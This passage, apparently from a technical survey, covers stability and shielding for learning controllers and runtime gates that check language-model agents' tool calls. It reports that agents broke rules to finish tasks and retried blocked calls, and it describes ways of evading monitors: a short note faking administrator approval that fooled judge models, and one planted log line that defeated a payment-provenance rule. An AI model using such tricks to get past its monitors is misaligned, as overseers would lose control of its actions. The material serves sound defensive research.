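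The robustness degree measures how far a run may deviate, and stability analysis can bound how far a modelling error will push it. For the k = 0.7 loop near zero, the earlier input-to-state bound limits the deviation to 2e if the model is wrong by at most e at each step. With k = 2.3, errors grow by 10% per step and can add up to 57e after 20 steps. A robustness degree of 0.1 therefore covers errors of just under 0.05 per step for unlimited time in the stable loop, but only about 0.0017 per step for 20 steps in the unstable one.

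## Controllers that keep learning while they operate

A controller that keeps learning can correct for modelling error. If the real plant multiplies its state by 1.35 instead of the expected 1.2, the controller can detect the difference and react more strongly. But each adjustment produces an unverified controller.

Let θ stand for the adjustable parameters, such as the weights of a network. The closed loop then has two equations:

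x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t), θ(t))),

θ(t+1) = g(θ(t), x(t), u(t)).

When a controller keeps learning while it operates, its parameters θ are part of the closed loop's state, alongside x. A proof about the network at one value of θ covers only runs in which θ stays at that value.

A system can become unstable when a learner switches between controllers, even if each controller has been verified as stable on its own. Suppose one controller produces the loop x₁⁺ = 0.5x₁ + 5x₂, x₂⁺ = 0.5x₂, and another produces x₁⁺ = 0.5x₁, x₂⁺ = 5x₁ + 0.5x₂. Each loop is asymptotically stable and has its own Lyapunov function. If the learner alternates between them, the state goes from (0, 1) to (5, 0.5) and then to (2.5, 25.25), and it continues to grow about 25-fold every two steps. A single Lyapunov function that decreased under both controllers would rule out this growth, so none exists for this pair.

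### One Lyapunov function for two errors

In adaptive control, a formula continuously adjusts the controller's parameters while the plant runs. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) traces the field to the 1950s, when engineers wanted autopilots that could cope with widely varying flight conditions. An early method, the MIT rule of 1958, moved each parameter in the direction that reduced the squared error. It could destabilise the loop if the adjustments lagged behind the measurements, so engineers began to derive the formula from a Lyapunov function instead.

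A plant with one state variable shows how this works. Let ẋ = ax + u, where a is unknown, and suppose x should follow a reference model ẋₘ = −xₘ + r, where r is the command. The controller is u = θx + r. If θ had the value θ* = −1 − a, the plant would behave exactly like the model. The designer doesn't know θ*, so the controller starts with a guess and adjusts it according to the tracking error e = x − xₘ:

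θ̇ = −γxe, with γ > 0.

The tracking error then follows ė = −e + (θ − θ*)x. Now take a function that contains both the tracking error and the parameter error:

V = e² + (θ − θ*)²/γ.

Its rate of change is

V̇ = −2e² + 2(θ − θ*)xe − 2(θ − θ*)xe = −2e².

The adjustment formula makes the two terms containing the unknown θ* cancel. V therefore never rises, so both errors stay bounded. V also can't fall below zero, so the accumulated squared tracking error is at most V(0)/2. If the command is bounded, then e converges to zero.

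But V̇ is zero whenever e is zero, even if θ is wrong, so nothing forces the parameter to its true value. Take a = 1, r = 0, γ = 1 and θ* = −2, and start with θ = 0 and xₘ = 0. From x = 1, the state converges to zero while θ settles at −2.41. From x = 2, θ settles at −3.24. Both values stabilise the plant, but as the state approaches zero, it provides too little information to correct θ. A constant nonzero command would keep x away from zero, and θ would then converge to −2. With more parameters, convergence to the true values requires the signals to keep varying in enough different ways, a condition called persistent excitation.

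Learning also temporarily disturbs the plant. In the run from x = 1, the state first rises to 1.41 because θ = 0 provides no feedback. A rule such as □(x ≤ 1.2) therefore fails, although the loop is stable and x converges. V does imply the temporal rule □(|x| ≤ √5), or about 2.24, because it starts at 5 and never rises. To state that number in advance, however, the designer needs a bound on how wrong the first guess can be.

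### A lag that the proof left out

The cancellation in V̇ depends on assumptions about the plant. For a common type of adaptive controller, the textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) assumes that the designer knows the delay, an upper limit on the plant's complexity, and whether a positive input pushes the output up or down. In the early 1980s, Rohrs, Valavani, Athans and Stein showed that dynamics missing from the model can destabilise an adaptive loop despite its stability proof.

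Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, simulated this counterexample. The plant is stable even without a controller. The plant's model has one state variable, but the real system also has a fast lag between the controller and the plant, such as a motor might add. The command is a small constant plus an oscillation at 16.1 radians per second. At this frequency, the plant and the lag together delay the response by half a cycle, while the reference model delays it by less than a quarter. The plant can't follow the reference model's oscillation, so the error persists and, on average, pushes θ down.

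The loop would be stable with θ fixed at any value from about −17 to 0. Without a limit on θ, the simulated loop became unstable. In terms of the proof, the lag adds an error term to ė that doesn't cancel in V̇.

When Hussain and colleagues stopped θ from going below −16.7, all signals stayed bounded. They proved that the signals remain bounded for any bounded command, for a class of lags that includes this one. In the simulation, θ took 1,377 seconds to drift to the edge of the permitted range, so a 20-minute test would have ended before θ got there. The theorem guarantees less than the original proof did. With a constant command of 10, the loop stays bounded but oscillates forever instead of settling.

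Limiting the parameters in this way is called projection. *Connections Between Adaptive Control and Optimization in Machine Learning* (Gaudio, Gibson and colleagues, 2019) describes two other remedies and compares them with methods for training neural networks. A dead zone pauses the adjustment while the error is no larger than the expected noise, much as early stopping ends training. The σ-modification adds a term that constantly pulls the parameters towards zero, as regularisation does.

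The leak can prevent the state from converging to zero. In the example with a = 1, if the adjustment formula becomes θ̇ = −xe − 0.01θ, the state again falls almost to zero, and the leak then slowly weakens the feedback. Once θ rises above −1, the loop is unstable, and at around time 210 the state jumps back to about 0.7. Later bursts are smaller, and the state finally settles at 0.1. The loop therefore satisfies ◇□(|x| ≤ 0.11) but no longer converges to zero.

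Writers on adaptive control often cite the crash of the X-15, a NASA rocket plane, on November 15, 1967. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky reproduced the aircraft's behaviour with a detailed model of its adaptive controller. NASA (2015) agrees that the control system contributed, but reports that an electrical fault in an onboard experiment started the accident. An oscillation in the control system then prevented the pilot from recovering the aircraft's pitch, and a modified instrument that didn't show its mode added to the confusion. The accident therefore can't be attributed to the adjustment formula alone. For its Space Launch System rocket, NASA kept a conventional controller with fixed settings and let the adaptive part strengthen or weaken that controller's response.

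### Policy updates inside a certified region

Reinforcement learning adjusts a controller, or policy, by trial and error, and some of its trials could wreck a machine. In 2017, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, proposed making only trials from which the controller can still recover. The method starts with a policy that is stable in some small region, a Lyapunov function V, and a statistical model that gives a range for each possible next state. It then repeats these steps:

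1. Improve the policy using the current model.
2. Find the largest level set of V in which V falls under the new policy, even for the worst next state in the range.
3. Try the most informative action whose worst next state is still inside this level set.
4. Add the measurement to the model, which narrows the ranges.

For instance, suppose the plant's factor in the k = 0.7 loop with V = |x| is known only to lie between 1.1 and 1.3. In the worst case, the state shrinks as long as 1.3x − 1 < x, so the certified region extends to 3.33. At x = 2, the learner may try any input below 0.73, because the next state then stays below 1.3 × 2 + 0.73 = 3.33. If measurements narrow the factor to between 1.15 and 1.25, the region extends to 4, which is still short of the true edge at 5.

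Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, with a chosen probability, every region certified in this way lies inside the true region of attraction of its policy. If an update makes the region smaller, the operator can return to the previous policy. The proof requires limits on how abruptly the plant and the policy can change from one state to the next. Without these limits, a measurement at one state would give no information about nearby states.

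In the experiment, a network with two layers of 32 neurons learned to balance a simulated pendulum. The initial model had too small a mass and no friction. After 50 measurements the certified region had grown substantially, and the pendulum never fell. The experiment used narrower ranges than the theorem requires, so its confidence level applies to each state separately, not to the whole region at once. The method checks V on a grid, so it becomes impractical with many state variables.

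Work from 2026 has improved the individual steps. Hu and colleagues' method can work from noisy data, and Ledesma Martin and Pauli's takes only minutes for a small plant. Both methods certify a controller after training and before use, but checks this fast could also be run after each update. The old controller would keep running until the new one passed.

The operator should switch to a new controller only when the current state is inside that controller's certified level set. A learner that keeps switching also needs a shared Lyapunov function or a long enough wait between switches, as we saw with the alternating loops.

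### Shielding

Shielding applies a similar idea to temporal-logic rules. A monitor derived from these rules checks every action the learner proposes. If an action could make a violation unavoidable, the monitor replaces it with a safe one.

An example is the plant x⁺ = 1.2x + u, with inputs between −1 and 1 and the rule □(|x| ≤ 3). The designer first computes the set of states from which some sequence of inputs can keep |x| ≤ 3 forever. This set is the whole interval from −3 to 3, since an input of −1 moves a state of 3 to 2.6. The shield then permits an input only if the next state is also in this set. At x = 2.8, it permits inputs up to −0.36 and replaces any higher input.

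If a run starts in the set, every permitted action keeps it there, so the rule always holds. This guarantee doesn't depend on the learner, so it holds even for a randomly initialized network that has just started training.

The argument depends on the plant's model. If the real factor is 1.4, the permitted input of −0.36 moves the state from 2.8 to 3.56. Mitsch's *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning* describes ModelPlex, a tool for this problem that turns the model into a monitor that also checks whether the environment behaves as the proof assumes.

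A shield can allow for an uncertain model by forbidding more actions, which reduces the reward. Suppose the learner earns x points per step, so it does best by keeping x as close to 3 as possible. With an exact model, it can hold the state at 3. If the shield must allow for any factor between 1.1 and 1.3, it permits only inputs with 1.3x + u ≤ 3. When the true factor is 1.2, the best possible average is then 2.73 points, a loss of 9%. Narrowing the range to between 1.18 and 1.22 cuts the loss to 2%.

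The more general drawback, according to Mitsch, is that shielding confines the learner to options that engineers have already verified. Frequent interventions are also undesirable in themselves. One remedy is to add the monitor's safety margin to the reward, so that the learner is penalised for an unsafe proposal immediately instead of after a crash.

In the car-following study by Prebet and colleagues, a shield that braked whenever the network broke the control rule could have prevented almost all the simulated crashes.

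Shields can also enforce deadlines. The k = 0.7 controller takes 11 steps to bring the state from 4 to within 0.1 of zero, so it misses a ten-step deadline by one step. A shield for this deadline permits only actions after which the state could still reach the goal in time under full force. It would accept the controller's first nine inputs and change the tenth from −0.25 to −0.33 or lower. Without a deadline, a shield has no basis for rejecting an action that only delays reaching the goal, so the designer has to add a deadline or a measure of progress to enforce ◇(goal).

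### What no finite sample can teach

A shield needs a model. Without one, a controller has to learn to satisfy a temporal rule from experience alone. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, proved that for most LTL formulas no algorithm can do this with a guarantee. The guarantee they considered is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm finds a policy whose probability of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible. This must hold in any environment with finitely many states, and the number of samples may depend on ε, δ and the size of the environment, but not on its unknown transition probabilities.

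The proof compares two environments. Both start in a state g and offer two buttons. In the first, each press of button 1 leads to the goal h with probability p, and each press of button 2 leads to a trap q with probability p. Otherwise the state stays the same. In the second, the buttons are swapped. The rule is ◇h, which requires eventually reaching h. Always pressing the button that can lead to h satisfies the rule with probability 1, and always pressing the other button never satisfies it.

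Until the learner has left g at least once, the two environments look identical, and it can only guess. After N presses, the probability that nothing has happened is (1 − p)^N. A learner that guesses is wrong at least half the time in one of the two environments, so it needs

½(1 − p)^N ≤ δ, which gives N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

For δ = 0.1, this is 16 presses if p = 0.1, 1,609 if p = 0.001, and 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Since the learner doesn't know p, no fixed number of samples is enough. The rule □¬q fails for the same reason.

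Yang and colleagues extend the argument to every LTL formula whose truth can't always be settled within some fixed number of steps. Formulas that can be settled this way are learnable. For example, with a ten-step deadline and p = 0.001, even the right button reaches the goal only 1% of the time, so a learner that picks the wrong one is within 0.01 of the best possible success probability.

When published learning algorithms were run on the two-button problem, the number of samples they needed for a 90% success rate rose steeply as p fell. Convergence has the same difficulty, because it requires the run to stay near the equilibrium forever. A learner could not tell from finite samples which button leads to a state where the run settles.

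Researchers have found several ways to avoid the theorem's conclusion, each with a drawback. Some algorithms output the accuracy they achieved, which may be no better than a guess. Others assume a known minimum for the transition probabilities. If p is at least 0.01, for example, the lower bound for δ = 0.1 is only 161 presses. Berkenkamp and colleagues rely on similar prior knowledge when they assume limits on abrupt changes.

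A third approach discounts the future, so reaching the goal later is worth less. Suppose each step of delay reduces the goal's value by 1%. With p = 0.001, always pressing the right button is worth 0.09 and pressing the wrong one is worth 0, so if ε = 0.1, a policy that never reaches the goal counts as good enough. The discounted problem may be easier to learn, but a guarantee for it does not apply to ◇h.

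Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, learn controllers from STL rules, including rules with nested time limits. The learner receives the plant's state and a compact memory of how much of the rule the run has satisfied so far. In several simulated tasks with long rules, their controllers satisfied the rules more often than those from earlier methods. They prove that any policy with the maximum return of 1 satisfies the rule with probability 1. This result is consistent with the theorem, because finite samples can't confirm that the return is exactly 1.

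Bozkurt and colleagues also avoid maximising the average robustness degree. A policy with a robustness of 10 in 20% of its runs and −1 in the rest averages 1.2, higher than a policy that always scores 0.5, but it breaks the rule in 80% of its runs.

### After an update nobody foresaw

After an unplanned update, such as one caused by a software bug or retraining on bad data, whether a guarantee still holds depends on what its proof assumes about the learner.

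| Method | Promise | Updates it covers | What else must remain true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof for a fixed controller | Any property proved | None | The plant matches its model |
| Adaptive control | Bounded errors, and the tracking error converges to zero | Only those made by the adjustment formula | The plant has the assumed structure |
| Updates in a certified region | Convergence from that region | Those that pass a new check | The statistical ranges contain the real plant |
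| Shield | A safety rule or a deadline | Any update to the learner | The shield is unchanged and its model is right |

A shield covers the most updates because it checks single actions instead of the whole controller, and a Lyapunov function can be used in the same way. For the plant x⁺ = 1.2x + u, a monitor could permit an input only if |x⁺| ≤ 0.95|x|. The state then converges to zero from any start between −4 and 4, whatever the learner proposes. Enforcing convergence leaves the learner much less room to experiment than enforcing the rule □(|x| ≤ 4). At x = 1, the monitor permits only inputs from −1 to −0.25, while a shield for that rule would permit every input. At x = 4, the monitor permits only u = −1, which is full force.

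Both kinds of monitor can fail under the sort of lag that Rohrs and colleagues studied. Suppose the motor applies each input one step late and the shield for □(|x| ≤ 3) doesn't account for this. At x = 2, the shield permits an input of 0.6, since the next state should be exactly 3. The motor first applies the previous input, which was zero, and the state moves to 2.4. The 0.6 takes effect in the next step, and the state reaches 3.48.

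## Software and language-model agents

A monitor that checks a motor's inputs can also check the actions of software. A language-model agent is a program in which a language model works on a task by calling tools, such as a database search or a bank transfer, and reading their results. The agent's run is the log of these calls.

Temporal logic is easy to apply to software and language-model agents because it needs only statements that are true or false at each step. Stability also requires an equilibrium and a way to measure the distance between states. Some software has both because it regulates a number, such as the response time of the auction website in Cámara and colleagues' work, which has a target value. An agent that books flights has no obvious equilibrium or measure of distance between states.

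### Stability as a software pattern

At Ferrari's Formula 1 team, control engineers design a controller as a diagram. Software engineers then turn it into C code and optimise it by hand, which can introduce errors. Caldas, Ghzouli and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Mapping Control Theory and Software Engineering Properties using Specification Patterns*, looked for a way to check that such code still has the control properties of the design. They used specification patterns, a catalogue of common requirements with matching formulas. Nesting the pattern for "always" inside the one for "eventually" gave them a formula for stability:

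◇□( |v − v_eq| ≤ α ),

where v is the measured value, v_eq its equilibrium value and α a permitted margin.

They matched only stability and left settling time, overshoot and steady-state error for later, although the catalogue has patterns with time limits. Even the match for stability is loose, because the loop with k = 2.3 satisfies a formula of this form around an unstable equilibrium.

Caldas and colleagues tested the formula on a simulated cruise control that keeps a safe distance from the car ahead. For this test they dropped the absolute value and required only that the gap eventually stay more than 5% above the safe distance. A car that stops while the one ahead drives away satisfies this requirement, so the tested formula no longer describes an equilibrium.

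They generated code for three scenarios and checked each with DIVINE, a model checker for C++ programs. The formula held for a car that was always at a safe distance and for one that recovered from an unsafe distance, but failed for one that could not recover. These results agreed with the simulations, but three scenarios can't show that the formula and the control property are equivalent.

### Rules over tool calls

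Suppose an agent must never pay a customer before checking that customer's identity. For each customer c, the rule is

¬pay(c) W verified(c).

The operator W, "weak until", means that the left side holds until the right side does, or forever if the right side never does. A gate, which is a shield for tool calls, examines each call before it runs:

| Step | Proposed call | Verified so far | Gate's decision |
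|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find Ana's account | Nobody | Allow |
| 2 | Pay Ana 40 euros | Nobody | Block |
| 3 | Check Ana's identity (result: match) | Nobody | Allow |
| 4 | Pay Ana 40 euros | Ana | Allow |
| 5 | Pay Ben 25 euros | Ana | Block |

The executed calls, at steps 1, 3 and 4, satisfy the rule. Without the variable c, Ana's identity check would also have allowed the payment to Ben.

Agent frameworks differ in how they express such rules. In *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025), each rule has a trigger, a condition to check and a response. One example rule is triggered by a bank transfer, checks whether the recipient is outside the family, and asks the user for approval if so. Other responses are to stop the agent, run a different action or have the model reconsider. The language has no temporal operators, so anyone writing a condition about earlier steps has to write the code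 that keeps track of them.

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present Agent-C, which has the operators Before, After, Seq, Forall and Exists. The payment rule becomes

Before( pay(c), True, check_identity(d), c = d and output = match ).

When the model generates a call, Agent-C adds it to the log and uses the solver Z3 to check whether any continuation could still satisfy all the rules. If none could, Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another.

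Kamath and colleagues tested this on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks with a simulated customer, using models from 2025. The table gives the percentage of tasks in which the agent followed every encoded rule and the percentage in which it also completed the task.

| Agent and task set | Rules kept, no gate | Rules kept, Agent-C | Completed within the rules, no gate | Completed within the rules, Agent-C |
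|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 100% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 100% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 100% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 100% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7% | 100% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% | 100% | 17.3% | 35.8% |

The 100% figures are expected, because the gate enforces the same rules used to judge the runs. They show that the program works but don't show whether the rules capture the company's policy. The completion figures are more informative. With AgentSpec, Qwen3-32B kept the airline rules in only 79.3% of tasks but completed 38.7% without breaking them, slightly more than with Agent-C.

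### What a gate can enforce

An agent that does nothing also satisfies the payment rule. Adding ◇paid(Ana) would require the payment, but a gate has trouble enforcing such a rule. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) proves that a gate that acts before each call and never interferes with a compliant run can enforce only safety properties. The proof assumes that the gate can always determine whether each predicate is true.

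Ray gives the example "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". Once a payment has gone through, the gate can't undo it if no confirmation follows. Blocking the payment would interfere with runs in which the agent would have confirmed it.

Most agent sessions end, however, and the end can serve as a deadline. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) uses a gate that refuses the agent's "done" call while a required action is outstanding. The gate stops enforcing this after a preset number of calls, so the action may still not be completed. Agent-C marks a session as an error if it ends with an obligation unmet, and its proof of compliance covers only sessions that end without that mark.

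### The effect on completed tasks

The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that blocking individual unsafe actions does not by itself ensure that agents complete tasks safely. Anand and colleagues saw agents repeatedly retry blocked tool calls, so they designed MENTOR to also name a permitted call that would make progress. They count a task as solved only if all five attempts succeed. With MENTOR, GPT-5.4 mini's score rose from 34% to 61% on airline tasks and from 21% to 40% on retail tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained only 3 percentage points on retail tasks, which is within the margin of error.

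Results from other gates are mixed. In Wang and colleagues' tests with a simulated household robot, AgentSpec stopped every hazardous task. Without it, the robot had carried out 79% of the breakage tasks, which were among the hazardous ones. With it, success on harmless tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. *LEANGUARD* (2026) reports that its gate, when it explained its decisions to the agent, lowered success on retail tasks by 7.9 percentage points but raised it by about 2.5 points on airline and telecom tasks.

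*NOMOS* (2026) reports no loss on retail tasks, but it counts a task as a success only if the agent completes it without breaking an encoded rule. A gate can appear to reduce success under a measure that ignores violations, simply because it stops agents from breaking rules to finish tasks.

The response to a violation also affects how well an agent follows a procedure. In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) gave seven models procedures of up to 50 tool calls and scored how well the models followed them. Blocking a bad call with a warning, but allowing it if the model repeated it, improved the score for five models. Gemma-4-31B's score, for example, rose from 0.79 to 0.96. With a stricter version that ended the run after repeated violations, three models scored lower than they did with no blocking.

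Following a procedure is also different from getting the right answer. Without a gate, DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 94% of the tasks correctly but scored only 0.74 for compliance, while Qwen3-Next-80B scored 0.87 for compliance and answered 43% correctly.

A gate and an agent form a closed loop, since each blocked call changes what the agent does next. Ray ran an agent on 949 tasks containing planted malicious instructions, with a small language model as the gate. The share of successful attacks fell from 4.7% to 0.4%, but the gate blocked 78% of calls, and task success fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. In a paired comparison on 389 tasks, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 5 succeeded only with it. Researchers therefore cannot determine how well an agent will perform with a gate from logs recorded without one.

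### When a predicate needs a judge

It is easy to check whether an agent called the payment tool, but deciding whether an email contains personal data requires judgement, usually by another language model. The guarantee is then only as reliable as that judgement. MENTOR uses a language model to turn the task description and free-text tool results into events. In Agent-C's tests, a call to an added tool, "action_confirmed", recorded the customer's approval in the log. If an agent calls that tool by mistake, the log will contain an approval that the customer never gave.

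Ray measured 23 judges on 132 instructions, 35 of which were malicious. With a target of missing at most 10% of the malicious ones, the judge Gemma-2-9B missed 1% but also blocked 78% of the harmless ones. With a 5% target, every judge had to block everything, because the method needs at least 19 malicious instructions in the calibration set for a 5% guarantee and each set contained only 17 or 18. This result is therefore weak evidence about the judges themselves. Manipulation had a clearer effect. Adding a 16-token note that claimed an administrator's approval raised the miss rate of 8 out of 11 judges by 20 to 60 percentage points.

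*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) uses fixed tests as its predicates instead of relying on judges. These tests check, for example, whether an argument matches a pattern or how many times the agent has called a tool. The verdicts are reproducible, but a pattern can only approximate a rule about meaning.

Even simple predicates can be checked only if the log contains the relevant events. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded runs against five rules of the form "a risky action needs an earlier approval". The rules flagged 70.1% of successful attacks and 29.3% of harmless runs. Because the recordings contained no approvals, the rules could detect only that an action was of a risky type. On banking tasks, where harmless runs also move money, the rules flagged 79.2%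 of harmless runs.

A rule about where a payment's recipient came from distinguished attacks better, but an attacker could defeat a simple version of it by planting one line of text in the log. This worked on 94–99% of the runs that the rule would otherwise have flagged. Kekatos and colleagues stopped this attack by linking each recipient to the lookup that produced it.

### A language model as a dynamical system

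Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, describe a language model in the terms of control theory. The state x(t) is the text so far, stored as a list of tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step, either the user or the model adds a token:

x(t+1) = x(t) followed by u(t), if the user supplies a token u(t),

x(t+1) = x(t) followed by the model's next token, otherwise.

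Because the text grows at every step, no state repeats, so this system has no equilibrium. One could define the state as only the last few tokens, but then a model that repeats the same word forever would be at equilibrium. If distance is the number of tokens that differ, such an equilibrium is automatically stable, like every equilibrium on the grid in the web-service example.

Bhargava and colleagues study reachability, meaning whether some short prompt can make a language model produce a given output. Their theorem bounds the outputs that a limited input can produce from a single self-attention head, the component through which tokens exchange information. The bound is calculated from the head's weights.

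Their results for whole models are empirical. They searched for prompts of up to ten tokens that would make Falcon-7b, Llama-7b and Falcon-40b produce a chosen next token after passages from Wikipedia. They found such a prompt for the passage's actual next token at least 97% of the time, and for the model's 75 most likely next tokens at least 85% of the time. Prompts of four tokens or fewer could make some of the least likely tokens the most likely.

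As with falsification, a failed search for a prompt does not prove that an output is unreachable. Ruling out an output requires an enclosure of the reachable set, which the theorem provides for a single attention head but not for a whole model.

*ProbGuard* (2025) models a whole agent's behaviour as a Markov chain, grouping situations into a finite set of states and learning the probability of moving from one to another. The monitor uses this chain to predict violations and intervene before they occur. In experiments with household robots and autonomous driving, this improved safety while preserving task performance. The method does not require a measure of distance between states, but its predictions depend on how well the learned chain matches the agent.

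Few sound results exist on convergence or bounded drift in complete agents, and none of the theorems described here provides one. The survey *When control meets large language models* (2026) covers work that treats a model's internal vectors as its state. Distances between these vectors are easy to define, but the survey describes making models as trustworthy as electromechanical systems as a goal for future research.

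### Distances between texts

Even with a proof of bounded drift, the distance might not reflect how harmful a change is. "Pay Ana 40 euros" and "Pay Ana 400 euros" differ by one character, while "Please transfer forty euros to Ana" is worded very differently from the first but has the same effect. Embeddings, the vectors a network assigns to texts, usually place texts with similar meanings close together. But a harmful change is not guaranteed to move the vector further than a harmless one, so an agent could stay within its drift limit and still pay ten times too much.

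Distances are more useful for quantities an agent affects, such as money spent or the rate of false alarms. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, notes that ordinary past-time temporal logic can require an alarm within a fixed number of steps but can't directly limit an error rate over a moving window. To enforce such a limit, the monitor has to keep a running total, as it does for accumulated error in a physical plant.

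The number of outstanding duties could similarly measure an agent's progress. If it fell at every step, it would be a ranking function and would prove that the agent finishes, but a language model may ignore a duty for many steps. With open models, MENTOR can make this less likely by adding ηb to the probability of a token that continues a useful call, where η is a fixed strength and b grows by one each time the model makes a different call. If only one token receives this boost, its probability after rescaling is at least

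ηb / (1 + ηb),

which is 91% when ηb = 10. The boost makes progress more likely but does not guarantee it, because it applies only while the model is writing a tool call, and the tool may still fail.
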